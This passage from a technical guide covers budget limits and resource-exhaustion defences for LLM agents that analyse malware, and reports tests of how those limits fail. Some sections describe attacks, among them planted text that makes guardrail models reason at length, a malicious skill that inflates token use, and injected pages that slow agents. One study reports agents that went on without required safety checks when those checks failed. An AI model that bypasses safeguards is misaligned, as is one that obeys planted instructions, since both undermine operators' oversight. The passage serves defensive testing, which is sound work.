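Each row adds up to $2.50. If the host crashes after dispatch, the 84 cents stay reserved until the outcome is known. In *Bounded Autonomy*, the run ends if the provider reports more usage than the gateway reserved, because the limit no longer holds.

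Reservations leave part of the budget unused. In one of Khan's runs, an agent had 5 cents for 40 small tasks. It completed 22 and stopped at 4.04 cents because the remaining budget couldn't cover the reservation for another call. The software had been reserving more than five times the actual cost. Counting tokens with the provider's tokenizer cuts the excess to 10% or less, but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call, or about a minute to a 40-call session. More accurate counting wouldn't help much in the example above, where the host reserves 84 cents for a 4-cent call mainly because the cache might have expired.

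### Sub-agents that share a budget

Suppose a session has 30,000 tokens left and starts two sub-agents, one to read a decryption routine and one to search the logs. If both check the balance before either starts its call, each can go ahead with a call that uses 25,000 tokens, and together they exceed the session's balance by 20,000. With reservations, the gateway sets aside 25,000 tokens for the request that arrives first, leaving 5,000. The other sub-agent then has to wait or make a smaller request.

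This works only if the gateway checks the balance and makes the reservation in one indivisible step. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), which describes a system for running long-lived agents, distinguishes a reservation from a preliminary check. A preliminary check can reject a request that is too large, but it doesn't set aside any of the balance, so both sub-agents in the example would pass it.

Khan tested this problem with three sub-agents running at the same time on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each made one call, which the software estimated would cost 0.031 cents and which actually cost 0.023 cents.

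| How the sub-agents shared the budget | Limit | Calls made | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the balance first, record spending afterwards | 0.060 cents | 3 | 0.069 cents |
| Reserve from a shared account, one at a time | 0.060 cents | 1 | 0.023 cents |
| Split the budget equally in advance | 0.060 cents | 0 | 0 |
| Split the budget equally in advance | 0.100 cents | 3 | 0.069 cents |

The sub-agents exceeded the limit in all 30 trials run without reservations. With the shared account or the equal split, they never exceeded it but got less work done. Two calls would have fitted within 0.060 cents, but the shared account allowed only one because the estimated cost per call was too high. The equal split allowed none because each share of 0.020 cents was smaller than the estimate.

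A shared budget suits sub-agents whose needs are hard to predict, while splitting the budget stops one sub-agent from using all of it. In both cases, the resources must come from the parent's budget. *Agent libOS* counts each sub-agent's usage against the sub-agent itself and every agent above it. *Concordat* (2026) describes a software library that instead subtracts a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's budget. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 30,000 tokens could have given a sub-agent minus 10,000 and ended up with 40,000. The next version fixed this. A host should reject negative amounts, particularly if the model can choose how much a sub-agent receives.

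### How ordinary operation gets around a limit

An agent can exceed its budget without any attack if the host loses track of what it has started or spent.

| Event | How the limit fails | What the host can do |
|---|---|---|
| The host restarts | Counters in memory go back to zero | Store the account on disk under the file's hash and the case number |
| An agent starts a sub-agent | The sub-agent receives a new budget | Take its allowance from the parent |
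| A tool starts a background job | The job continues after the session ends | Keep the account open until every job has ended |
| Usage data arrives late or not at all | The host counts the call as free | Keep the full reservation until the data arrives |

Restarts are a particular risk in malware analysis because a malformed file can crash the tools and perhaps the host. If the host then opens a new session with a full budget, the file can crash it again, leading to another session with a full budget. In *Bounded Autonomy*, each part of a task receives its ordinary budget only once, even after a restart or a change to the agent's name.

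Background jobs are harder to account for when they run on someone else's machines. If a request to a remote sandbox times out, the sandbox may still be running the file. *Agent libOS* never treats a timeout as evidence that an operation didn't happen, and it doesn't blindly repeat the operation. An analysis host can give each job an identifier and query the service before submitting the file again. Otherwise, the operator may pay for two runs and use up two uploads.

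Usage data can also go missing. Khan notes that the provider may leave out the final usage figures when a client cancels an answer partway through. If *Agent libOS* can't establish what an operation used, it charges the maximum it reserved. This keeps spending within the limit but can end a healthy session. In the $2.50 example, two lost connections at 84 cents each would leave at most 82 cents, too little to reserve for another full-size call. The host should therefore correct the charge when the real figures arrive and regularly compare its total with the provider's bill.

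### Three attacks on a budgeted agent

*Bounded Autonomy* tested its gateway on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for businesses such as airlines, shops and telephone companies. The agents used Qwen3.8-Flash or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The baseline was an undefended agent with the same tools and the same division of each task into steps.

The researchers ran three attacks, each at four levels. The first inserted up to four 128 KB messages into the context, where they stayed for later calls. The second put 64 to 512 KB of repetitive text into a single tool result. The third replaced one to four tool calls with false timeout errors and instructions to retry. The table shows the results with Qwen3.8-Flash at the heaviest level of each attack.

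| Attack | Tokens per task, undefended | Tokens per task, defended | Saving | Change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated padding | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 14 points lower |
| One oversized result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 points lower |
| False timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 5 points higher |

The defence worked best against oversized results. As results grew from 64 to 512 KB, the undefended agent's token use rose from 285,500 to 912,800, while the defended agent's stayed between 201,400 and 219,300. If a gateway limits the length of each result, an attacker gains nothing by adding text beyond that limit.

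The 5.1% saving against false timeouts is small, partly because this attack wasted fewer tokens to begin with. The undefended agent used 179,400 tokens per task without an attack, so the timeouts added 38,900. The defence avoided 11,100 of those, or 29%. By the same calculation, it avoided about 65% of the tokens added by padding and 96% of those added by oversized results. The false timeouts also arrived instantly, so the experiment didn't measure the time an agent loses waiting for real ones.

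Some of the 22.5% saving under the heaviest padding may come from tasks that the defence cut short, since the defended agent solved fewer tasks than the undefended one. The results with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were similar. Usage under the largest tool results fell from about 720,000 tokens to 186,000, but the defended agent solved fewer tasks at the heaviest levels of padding and false timeouts.

### A separate allowance for recovery

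When the gateway interrupts a task, *Bounded Autonomy* allows limited attempts to finish it. Before the session starts, the host reserves 10% of the total token limit for recovery and allows at most three attempts. All interrupted parts of the task share this pool, and nothing refills it. If recovery drew on the ordinary budget instead, an attacker could obtain more of that budget by causing interruptions.

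Before an attempt, the host must confirm the failure itself, account for outstanding costs and check whether the interrupted operation took effect. It then gives the agent a new context built from verified facts, without the suspect tool results. The table shows how much this helped with Qwen3.8-Flash, averaged over the attack levels.

| Attack | Tasks solved without recovery | Tasks solved with recovery | Share of the recovery pool used |
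|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated padding | 21% | 58% | 39% |
| One oversized result | 23% | 64% | 19% |
| False timeouts | 31% | 55% | 32% |

The gains range from 24 to 41 percentage points. Recovery is essential to this defence because, without it, the limits caused more tasks to fail than these attacks did. The undefended agent still solved 57% of tasks under the heaviest padding and 43% under the most false timeouts.

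A malware analysis host could use the same method, but the new context would have to be short. In the previous section's budget, 10% of the $5 maximum is 50 cents, which doesn't cover the 84-cent reservation for a full-size call. A 20,000-token context needs a reservation of only 12 cents, so the pool would cover several calls. The host would fill this context with findings it can check, such as addresses that appeared in sandbox traffic, and leave out the listing that caused the problem. The agent would lose any correct conclusions that the host couldn't verify, and malware analysis produces more of those than customer service does.

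### Safety checks that attackers can slow down

Some agents have a guardrail, a separate check that allows or blocks each action before the agent takes it. Many guardrails are language models, because a model can judge an action in context. But the context it reads may include text written by an attacker.

*From Shield to Target* showed in June 2026 that such text can make a guardrail write a much longer analysis. The planted text resembles the guardrail's own instructions for assessing risk, so the guardrail treats it as part of its task. In tests on guardrails built from eight different models, the attack made analyses 13 to 63 times as long as those for ordinary inputs. Two of the eight, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, date from 2024, but newer models aren't necessarily safer. The paper also reports that more capable models could produce even longer analyses because they followed the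 planted structure more closely. A filter trained to recognise planted instructions gave the attack text a near-zero score.

The delays can spread to other agents. In one test, a single guardrail call took more than 12 minutes. Agents that shared the guardrail but had not received the planted text waited about two minutes each, and total throughput fell by 23%.

A timeout on the guardrail doesn't solve the problem, because the host still needs a rule for actions the guardrail hasn't reviewed in time. The researchers tested allowing and blocking these actions on ten shopping tasks. The agent completed five of them when there was no attack. When the host allowed unreviewed actions after 30 seconds, the agent completed six tasks but submitted a payment without a safety review. When the host blocked them instead, it stopped 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed only three tasks.

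A fixed counter doesn't have this weakness, because it only adds up tokens, seconds or calls, and nothing written in the file can raise its limit. However, it doesn't check whether an action makes sense, so it would allow an agent to upload a confidential document to a public service as long as the upload quota had room.

Model-based monitors can still be useful for detecting waste. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) used GPT-4o to monitor another model's reasoning and stop it when it became repetitive. In one test, an attack made a small DeepSeek model write 34 times as much as in a normal answer. The monitor reduced this to 0.11 times, which suggests that it stopped the model well before the output reached normal length. The attacks targeted the monitored model, so they don't show how well the monitor would withstand an attack on itself.

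An analysis host can enforce the budget with counters and use a guardrail model only as an additional check. Each call to the guardrail needs its own reservation from the session budget, as well as limits on output and time. If the guardrail doesn't respond, an action such as another decompilation can go ahead, since it changes nothing outside the analysis machine and the counters limit its resource use. An action such as an upload or a firewall change should wait for a person's approval.

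### When the attacker wants the limit to take effect

A malware author may want to evade detection rather than increase the defender's costs. If a mail filter delivers every attachment it can't analyse in time, the author only has to make the analysis run out of time. The loops that defeated KLEE would be enough to stop symbolic execution, and padding could use up the token budget before the agent reached the important function. Stricter limits make this easier, because the author has to use up less time or fewer tokens.

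An agent may also continue a task after a check fails. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, gave seven models tasks with a required safeguard, such as scanning a file before uploading it. The agents went on without the safeguard in 41 of 249 runs when the researchers made it fail, and in 9 of 247 runs when the researchers put faults in randomly chosen tools. In 39 of these 50 cases, the agent still completed the task, so a user who looked only at the result would not have noticed. Agents also skipped a safeguard in a third of the runs with no fault.

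Ma and colleagues point out that an attacker might cause such a failure by using up an API quota that the scanner shares with other applications, though they didn't test this. A security team's agent could have the same problem when a reputation service refuses its lookups.

Telling the agent that a check has failed isn't enough. In 68 runs, agents planned to go on even after a tool had confirmed that the protection was missing. When the host blocked any action whose safeguard was incomplete, no action went ahead unprotected in 576 runs. Without this rule, unprotected actions went ahead in 97 runs. But blocking alone left many tasks unfinished. When safeguards failed, GPT-4o mini completed only 9 of 35 tasks. When the host also explained which permitted alternatives would provide the same protection, the model completed 21 of 33.

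### Reporting an unfinished analysis

The host should record an unfinished analysis separately from a clean verdict and give the reason it stopped, because "no malicious behaviour found" alone gives a mail filter or an analyst no sign that the agent never reached half the program. *Agent libOS* similarly marks a run with an unresolved operation as needing attention and doesn't count it as a success.

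The host needs a fixed rule for deciding which result applies. Before the session, it can list the steps that a clean verdict requires, such as unpacking the file, reading every function that triage found suspicious and running the program in a sandbox. If any step is incomplete when the session ends, the result is "unfinished", regardless of the model's report.

An interrupted analysis can still support a malicious verdict. If the agent showed in a sandbox that the program erases files and then ran out of budget, the host can report the program as malicious, because nothing in the unexplored code could make it safe. That code might contain further threats.

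### What to do with the file

After a stop, the team can choose among four main options, and an attacker can flood each of them.

| Option | When it fits | What a flood does |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the file in quarantine | Nobody needs it urgently | Legitimate attachments get stuck among hostile ones |
| Use a cheaper method | The cheaper method can answer the open question | Files queue for the sandbox |
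| Approve a larger budget | The host's record suggests that more work would help | The shared pool for the case runs out |
| Ask a human analyst | The file has reached an important machine, or the findings conflict | Analysts fall days behind |

Quarantine is the best default for an email attachment because a delay usually does little harm. It is less suitable for a program already running on a server. The team may have to disconnect the server to contain the program, and an intruder could exploit this default to make the team shut down its own systems. An analyst should decide whether to disconnect the server.

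A method that uses fewer resources, such as a sandbox run without a model, can reveal malicious behaviour. But a program that waits for a certain number from the network may do nothing in a sandbox that never sends it. If the method finds nothing, the file should therefore stay "unfinished" unless the method covers the missing step. Otherwise, an attacker could exhaust the resources for the thorough analysis to get the file into a weaker one.

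A **larger budget** needs approval from someone other than the agent. In *Concordat*, the model can request a decision from a person but can't make it itself. The approver should see the host's record of what stopped the session and which findings the host has verified, because text in the analyzed file may have influenced the model's request. *Reveree* found that spending more money often doesn't help.

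A **human analyst** can recognise at a glance that a loop only copies a byte, and then narrow the question for another automated run. But analysts' time is the scarcest of these resources. Suppose an attacker sends 200 different files that all exceed the session limit, and each takes an analyst 20 minutes. Reviewing them all would take almost 67 hours, or nearly three days for three analysts working eight hours a day. They might not reach the one file that matters until the end.

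The other options also have limited capacity. If each sandbox run takes ten minutes and the team has eight sandboxes, the 200 files take more than four hours. Hostile files with a few easily verified findings could also use up the shared pool for budget extensions.

Three rules keep such a flood manageable:

- **Rank files by the harm they could do.** As with reputation lookups, the order of arrival shouldn't decide which file comes first.
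- **Group similar files.** An analyst can examine one file from a group that shares the same unpacking code. If it is malicious, the team can block the whole group. If it seems harmless, the verdict should cover only that file, because an attacker could hide a dangerous file among harmless lookalikes.
- **Limit each group's share of the queue.** The limit should apply to files with similar code as well as to files from the same sender, since an attacker can easily change the sender's address.

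The mail filter must not release unexamined files just because the queue is full. If it released every file that nobody had examined within 48 hours, an attacker could get a file through by keeping the analysts busy for two days. The filter can instead reject the message after 48 hours and tell the recipient, who can ask a legitimate sender to deliver the file another way.

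## Testing whether the limits hold

A host can have every limit described so far and still fail to stop a session. A developer may have left a library's automatic retries on, or a background job may outlive the session that started it. The configuration looks correct in both cases, so the team has to cause such failures on purpose and measure what happens.

### How common limits are in published tool servers

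Zhang and colleagues searched the code of 3,830 public repositories of MCP servers and their connection software for limits on tokens or context, rate of use, turns or tool calls, and spending. They found at least one of these four kinds of limit in 71 repositories (1.9%). Sixty-seven of them had one kind, four had two or three, and none had all four.

The researchers searched for typical patterns in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go. They read 20 repositories with a match and 20 without, and all 40 classifications were correct. A further check of 80 repositories without a match found no missed limit.

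The scan covered tool servers, but most of these limits belong in the host. A server that runs a decompiler usually has no information about what the model costs. The 1.9% figure is therefore a good reason not to rely on tool servers to limit themselves, but it doesn't measure how many agents run without limits.

A code scan also can't detect limits outside the repository, such as control groups, a gateway or a spending cap in the provider's account, and it can't show that a limit works. It would count code that compares spending with a maximum after each call as a safeguard, although Khan's experiment showed that such checks let agents overspend.

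### Six tests and their pass conditions

The tests below use the example budget from earlier, which starts at $2.50 and 40 calls and allows 8,000 tokens per tool result and 30 minutes in total. For most of them, the team replaces the real tool or service with a small stand-in program that produces the same failure every time. The stand-in also counts the requests it receives, because the host's log may not include a library's automatic retries.

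| Test | How to cause the failure | The host passes if |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that always fails | The decompiler's stand-in returns an error with new wording each time | It refuses a sixth attempt, and the agent tries another method or the file ends as "unfinished" |
| A job that never finishes | The sandbox's stand-in always reports "running", with a changing number of remaining items | It makes no model calls while waiting, cancels the job at the time limit and marks the file "unfinished" |
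| An oversized listing | The stand-in returns 64 KB, 512 KB and 50 MB of code, with a marker near the end | The model receives at most 8,000 tokens plus the full size, and can find the marker by searching the stored copy |
| A burst of 429 responses | The reputation service's stand-in refuses every request from 20 parallel sessions | The stand-in receives at most four requests per lookup, and the report lists each lookup as "not checked" |
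| Path explosion | A harmless program compares 40 input bytes with a stored list and prints a line only if exactly 20 match | The engine stops at 1,000 live states, and the host reports "not reached" and refuses a retry with more time |
| Parallel sub-agents near the budget | With $1 left, three sub-agents each request a call that needs an 84-cent reservation | The gateway sends one call, and spending plus reservations stay within the limit |

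The path explosion test should also include a second program that checks a cryptographic hash of its input, which tests the time limit outside the tool instead of the cap on live states. In the sub-agent test, the team should also kill the host just after it sends the call, then check that the 84 cents is still reserved after the restart.

A test can miss a broken limit if another limit stops the attack first. When Zhang and colleagues replayed six types of recorded attack, the growth limit stopped five of them before any other limit did. Switching off any one of the other limits made no difference to those five, so the researchers couldn't tell from the replays whether the others worked. They then built usage patterns that stayed just below the growth limit. One grew by 9,999 tokens per turn, one less than the limit allowed, and the limit on context size stopped it at the third turn. A team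 can test its own limits the same way, and can also test each one with the others switched off.

Testers should record which limit ended each session. The host's limits stopped 23 of 25 live attack sessions. The other two ended because the provider rejected an oversized request, so they don't show that the host's limits work.

### Five measures

The team first runs each task several times without a fault, to get a benign baseline. It can then calculate:

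1. **Amplification:** resource use in the test divided by the median of the benign runs. Tokens, processor time and elapsed time each need their own factor.
2. **Spending after the limit was reached:** everything the provider bills beyond the limit, including the call that crossed it. If the gateway reserves money before each call, this should be zero.
3. **Time until all processes stop:** the time from the moment a limit takes effect until the control group is empty and every remote job has ended.
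4. **Benign tasks wrongly stopped:** the share of ordinary files on which the host stopped the agent, but which the agent can finish when the team lifts the limit.
5. **Files left without a verdict:** the share of a realistic queue that ends as "unfinished". The team should also count unfinished files that the host reported as clean, and that number has to be zero.

A host that ended every session after one call would have low amplification and no overspending, but it would leave almost every file without a verdict.

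A small test can't prove that false stops are rare. If the host wrongly stops none of *n* benign tasks, the true rate of false stops could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Zhang and colleagues apply this rule to 210 benign scenarios in which their growth limit never took effect, and get an upper bound of 1.4%. With 20 files and no false stops, the bound would be 15%.

### Judging an illustrative set of results

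Suppose the team runs each test ten times and records the worst result. The baseline is an ordinary 20-call session with about 1 million input tokens. All figures are illustrative.

| Test | Token amplification | Spent past the limit | Time until all processes stopped | Observation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that always fails | 1.3 | $0 | 1 s | Five attempts | Pass |
| Job that never finishes | 0.9 | $0 | 47 min | The remote sandbox kept running | Fail |
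| Oversized listing | 1.2 | $0 | 1 s | Same token use for all three sizes | Pass |
| Burst of 429 responses | 1.1 | $0 | 2 s | 16 requests per lookup | Fail |
| Path explosion | 1.1 | $0 | 3 s | Stopped at 1,000 live states | Pass |
| Parallel sub-agents | 1.4 | $0 | 1 s | One call sent | Pass |

This host isn't ready, although its token use and spending look excellent. Retries are probably still on in the service's client library, because the host made 16 requests, which is what you get when the library makes four attempts for each of four by the host's own code. A session with 15 lookups could then send 240 requests, and three such sessions would use up the agents' daily limit of 700 lookups. The team has to turn off the library's retries and make the host cancel the remote sandbox job when the session ends. It should then repeat all six tests, because a fix can break something else.

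The team also analyzes 60 ordinary files. The host stops five sessions, but the agent finishes three of those five files when given twice the budget, so the host wrongly stopped three of 60 sessions, or 5%. This is consistent with the earlier target, which accepted overruns in 10% of runs, but it doesn't show that the true rate is below 10%. If the true rate were 10%, a sample of 60 would still contain three or fewer false stops about one time in seven.

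In a mixed queue of 200 files, 31 end as "unfinished", and the host reports none of those as clean. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them takes an analyst more than ten hours. Before it deploys the agent, the team has to decide whether it has that time.

Such tests are cheap. Sixty runs at $2.50 cost at most $150 if no session earns an extension.

### AgentDoS: a search for unknown flaws

The six tests cover only failures the team has thought of. Luo, Dai and colleagues, in *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (2026), a paper at the USENIX Security conference, present AgentDoS, a program that searches for others. It uses directed fuzzing, which means trying many varied inputs aimed at particular places in a program's code:

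1. AgentDoS searches the agent's source code for places that store data in memory or on disk. It determines whether the agent frees the space after one exchange, at the end of the session or never.
2. It discards places that users can't influence or that already have a size limit.
3. For each remaining place, a language model writes an ordinary-sounding request that should make the agent run that code.
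4. AgentDoS measures how much memory or disk space the request uses, has the model rewrite the most promising requests and tries again. It stops when the agent no longer responds or when 20 minutes have passed.

Luo and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agents with GPT-4.1 and found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of them. They confirmed all 36 by hand. The search took about six hours and cost $44 per agent on average. An older fuzzer found only three of these flaws, although the researchers gave it the same target locations. It often reached the right code, but its requests didn't use enough memory or disk space to cause a failure.

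One vulnerable agent limited the length of each download and the number of turns in a session, but never deleted the files. An attacker could fill the disk by starting one session after another. An analysis host has the same flaw if it keeps every unpacked archive, and the six tests above could miss it because none runs a long series of sessions. A seventh test should run 100 ordinary sessions in a row and compare free disk space and memory before and after. The developers of AutoGPT, another of the 20 agents, fixed a similar flaw by limiting each download to 100 MB and each working directory to 1 GB. AutoGPT now also deletes the directory after each task.

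AgentDoS probably missed many flaws. The paper reports that AgentDoS found 36 of 38 (94.7%), but the two it missed came from a sample of only 103 places that it had not flagged. If all of the roughly 2,000 unflagged places contain flaws at the same rate, AgentDoS missed about 39 and found only about half of the total. This estimate is rough because it rests on two cases and several places can share one flaw.

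AgentDoS also covers only memory and disk space. It found nothing in Bisheng, where Hou and colleagues confirmed a runaway loop by static analysis. It needs the agent's source code, and Luo and colleagues share AgentDoS only with researchers they have vetted.

### Clawdrain: a malicious add-on in a complete agent

An attack can have a different effect in a complete agent, which sends long instructions with every call and can write its own scripts. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Clawdrain* with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. They installed a malicious skill, an add-on containing instructions and a script, and used commercial models through their normal interfaces. The skill required several rounds of fake verification, each with a long list of numbers, before it returned the correct data. The table compares the strongest version with ordinary requests.

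| Model | Input tokens, ordinary request | Input tokens, attack | Amplification factor | Cost per request | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | 16.4 | $0.02 to $0.29 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 | 2.9 | $0.008 to $0.023 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 | 5.1 | $0.19 to $1.01 | No |

The figures are medians, and the costs ignore discounts for caching. The factors ranged from 2.7 to 16.4 across the three versions of the attack. These numbers replace the factor of 6 to 7 from an earlier version of the paper, which Zhang and colleagues cite.

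The factors are much smaller than the 658 that Zhou and colleagues measured for a similar attack, but that experiment counted output tokens, and its baseline answer was 87 tokens long. OpenClaw's ordinary requests already contain thousands of tokens of instructions and tool descriptions.

DeepSeek V4 Flash quickly wrote a script to generate the lists, so a list 40 times as long hardly changed its input use. The attack still almost tripled its input because the model had to reread its growing history at each step. A simulator without a command line would not have shown this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the most tokens but failed to return the expected result, so a test that counts an attack only if the agent completes the task would leave out this run.

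Dong and colleagues also recorded a run with Gemini in which the attack added nine model calls, six tool calls and 56 seconds. A user may see the extra calls in a chat window, but a scheduled session may display nothing while it runs. No one watches most mail filter sessions, so the team should check whether its logs and alarms reveal the attack.

### OTora: delays that leave the answer correct

*OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that slow an agent down without changing its answer. The attack program first searches for text that leads the agent to open the attacker's web page. It then optimizes the text on that page, which combines a hard reasoning problem with an instruction that keeps affecting later turns. It selects versions that work reliably, cause long reasoning and still let the agent complete the task correctly.

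The agents performed simulated shopping, email and operating-system tasks. With ordinary access to GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the researchers got the agents to open the page in 39% to 58% of cases. With access to the internals of Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-OSS-120B, they succeeded in 89% to 95% of cases.

After the Llama agent opened the page, the average shopping task took 325 seconds instead of 30 and used 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens. Accuracy was 96%, compared with 95% without the attack. Across the three models in this part of the experiment, reasoning increased 5 to 11 times. These models date from 2023 to 2025, so the increases may not apply to current models.

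A team that checks only whether the verdict is correct would miss such an attack. To test for it, the team can have the agent analyze a harmless program twice, once unchanged and once with a difficult, irrelevant puzzle in its text. For example, the agent could pass if it reaches the same verdict both times and the session with the puzzle uses at most 1.5 times the tokens and time of the other.

### What each method can find

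| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Static search for loops | Cycles in the agent's code that have no limit | Loops that depend on how a tool or attacker behaves |
| Scan for safeguards | Code that looks like a limit | Limits outside the repository, and limits that don't work |
| Tests with stand-ins | Whether the host stops a known failure | Failures the team hasn't thought of |
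| Replay of recorded attacks | When a limit would have stopped them | How a newer model would respond |
| Directed fuzzing | Unknown ways to fill memory or disk | Token use and solver time |
| Attack on a complete agent | Costs from long context, scripts and recovery | Behavior in other agents and with other models |
| Optimized delay attack | Slow sessions with correct answers | Faults in background jobs or accounting |

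Tests with stand-ins are the best place to start because they use few resources and have a clear pass condition. A team using a vendor's agent can run these tests only if it can replace the agent's tools. Otherwise, it has to measure the complete product. None of the published experiments here tested a malware analysis agent, so a team can use their methods but needs its own baseline.

### Signals to watch after deployment

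Real files will differ from the test set, so the team needs to monitor the agent in use.

| Signal | What a change may mean |
|---|---|
| Share of sessions stopped by each limit | An attack, a new kind of file or a limit that is too tight |
| Tokens and calls per verified finding | Padding or loops that stay below the limits |
| Difference between the host's records and the provider's bill | Missing usage data, or calls that bypass the gateway |
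| Processes and disk space left after a session | Jobs or files that outlive it |
| Requests per lookup | Retries in more than one layer |
| Number and age of unfinished files | A flood, or too few analysts |

A rise in stopped sessions should trigger an alarm only if it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the host runs 200 sessions a week and normally stops 10% of them, it stops about 20. It would stop 30 or more by chance in fewer than one week in fifty, so 30 is a reasonable alarm level. A sudden drop also deserves attention, because a limit may have stopped working.

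Slow attacks are harder to notice. Li and colleagues warn that relevance filters, monitoring and limits on reasoning don't fully prevent delays, especially when the attack is gradual. If token use rises by 20% in every session, every session may stay under its limit, but the weekly median will show the increase.

The session that triggers an alarm may not have caused the problem. Luo and colleagues describe an attacker who uses almost all of an agent's memory or disk space, so that the next ordinary user exceeds the limit. The host should therefore record how much memory or disk space each session leaves in use. Luo and colleagues also suggest that the system alert the operator or temporarily stop storing data when it detects abnormal use.

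### When to recalibrate

A team that changes models needs to set new limits. In the *Clawdrain* experiment, the median ordinary request used 13,337 input tokens with Gemini and 60,593 with Claude. A limit of three times the Gemini baseline, about 40,000 tokens, would stop a typical Claude request even without an attack. The two models ran through different interfaces, which may explain part of the difference, but a team that switches would face the same problem either way.

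Other changes need different checks:

- **A new decompiler version or setting** can make listings longer or shorter. The team should run it on the stored calibration files, compare the lengths, and repeat the tests for failing tools and oversized listings.
- **A change to the host, gateway or client library** can switch retries back on or break a counter. All six tests are necessary here, even if the limits stay the same.
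- **A new price or caching rule** changes dollar limits but not token limits. The team can recalculate costs from its records without running the agent again.
- **A new type of file** needs its own calibration runs.

The host shouldn't raise its limits automatically based on recent sessions, because an attacker could gradually push them up by sending files that each take slightly longer to analyze than the last. A person should check which files caused each increase before approving it, and the team should re-analyze the same set of benign files before every change.
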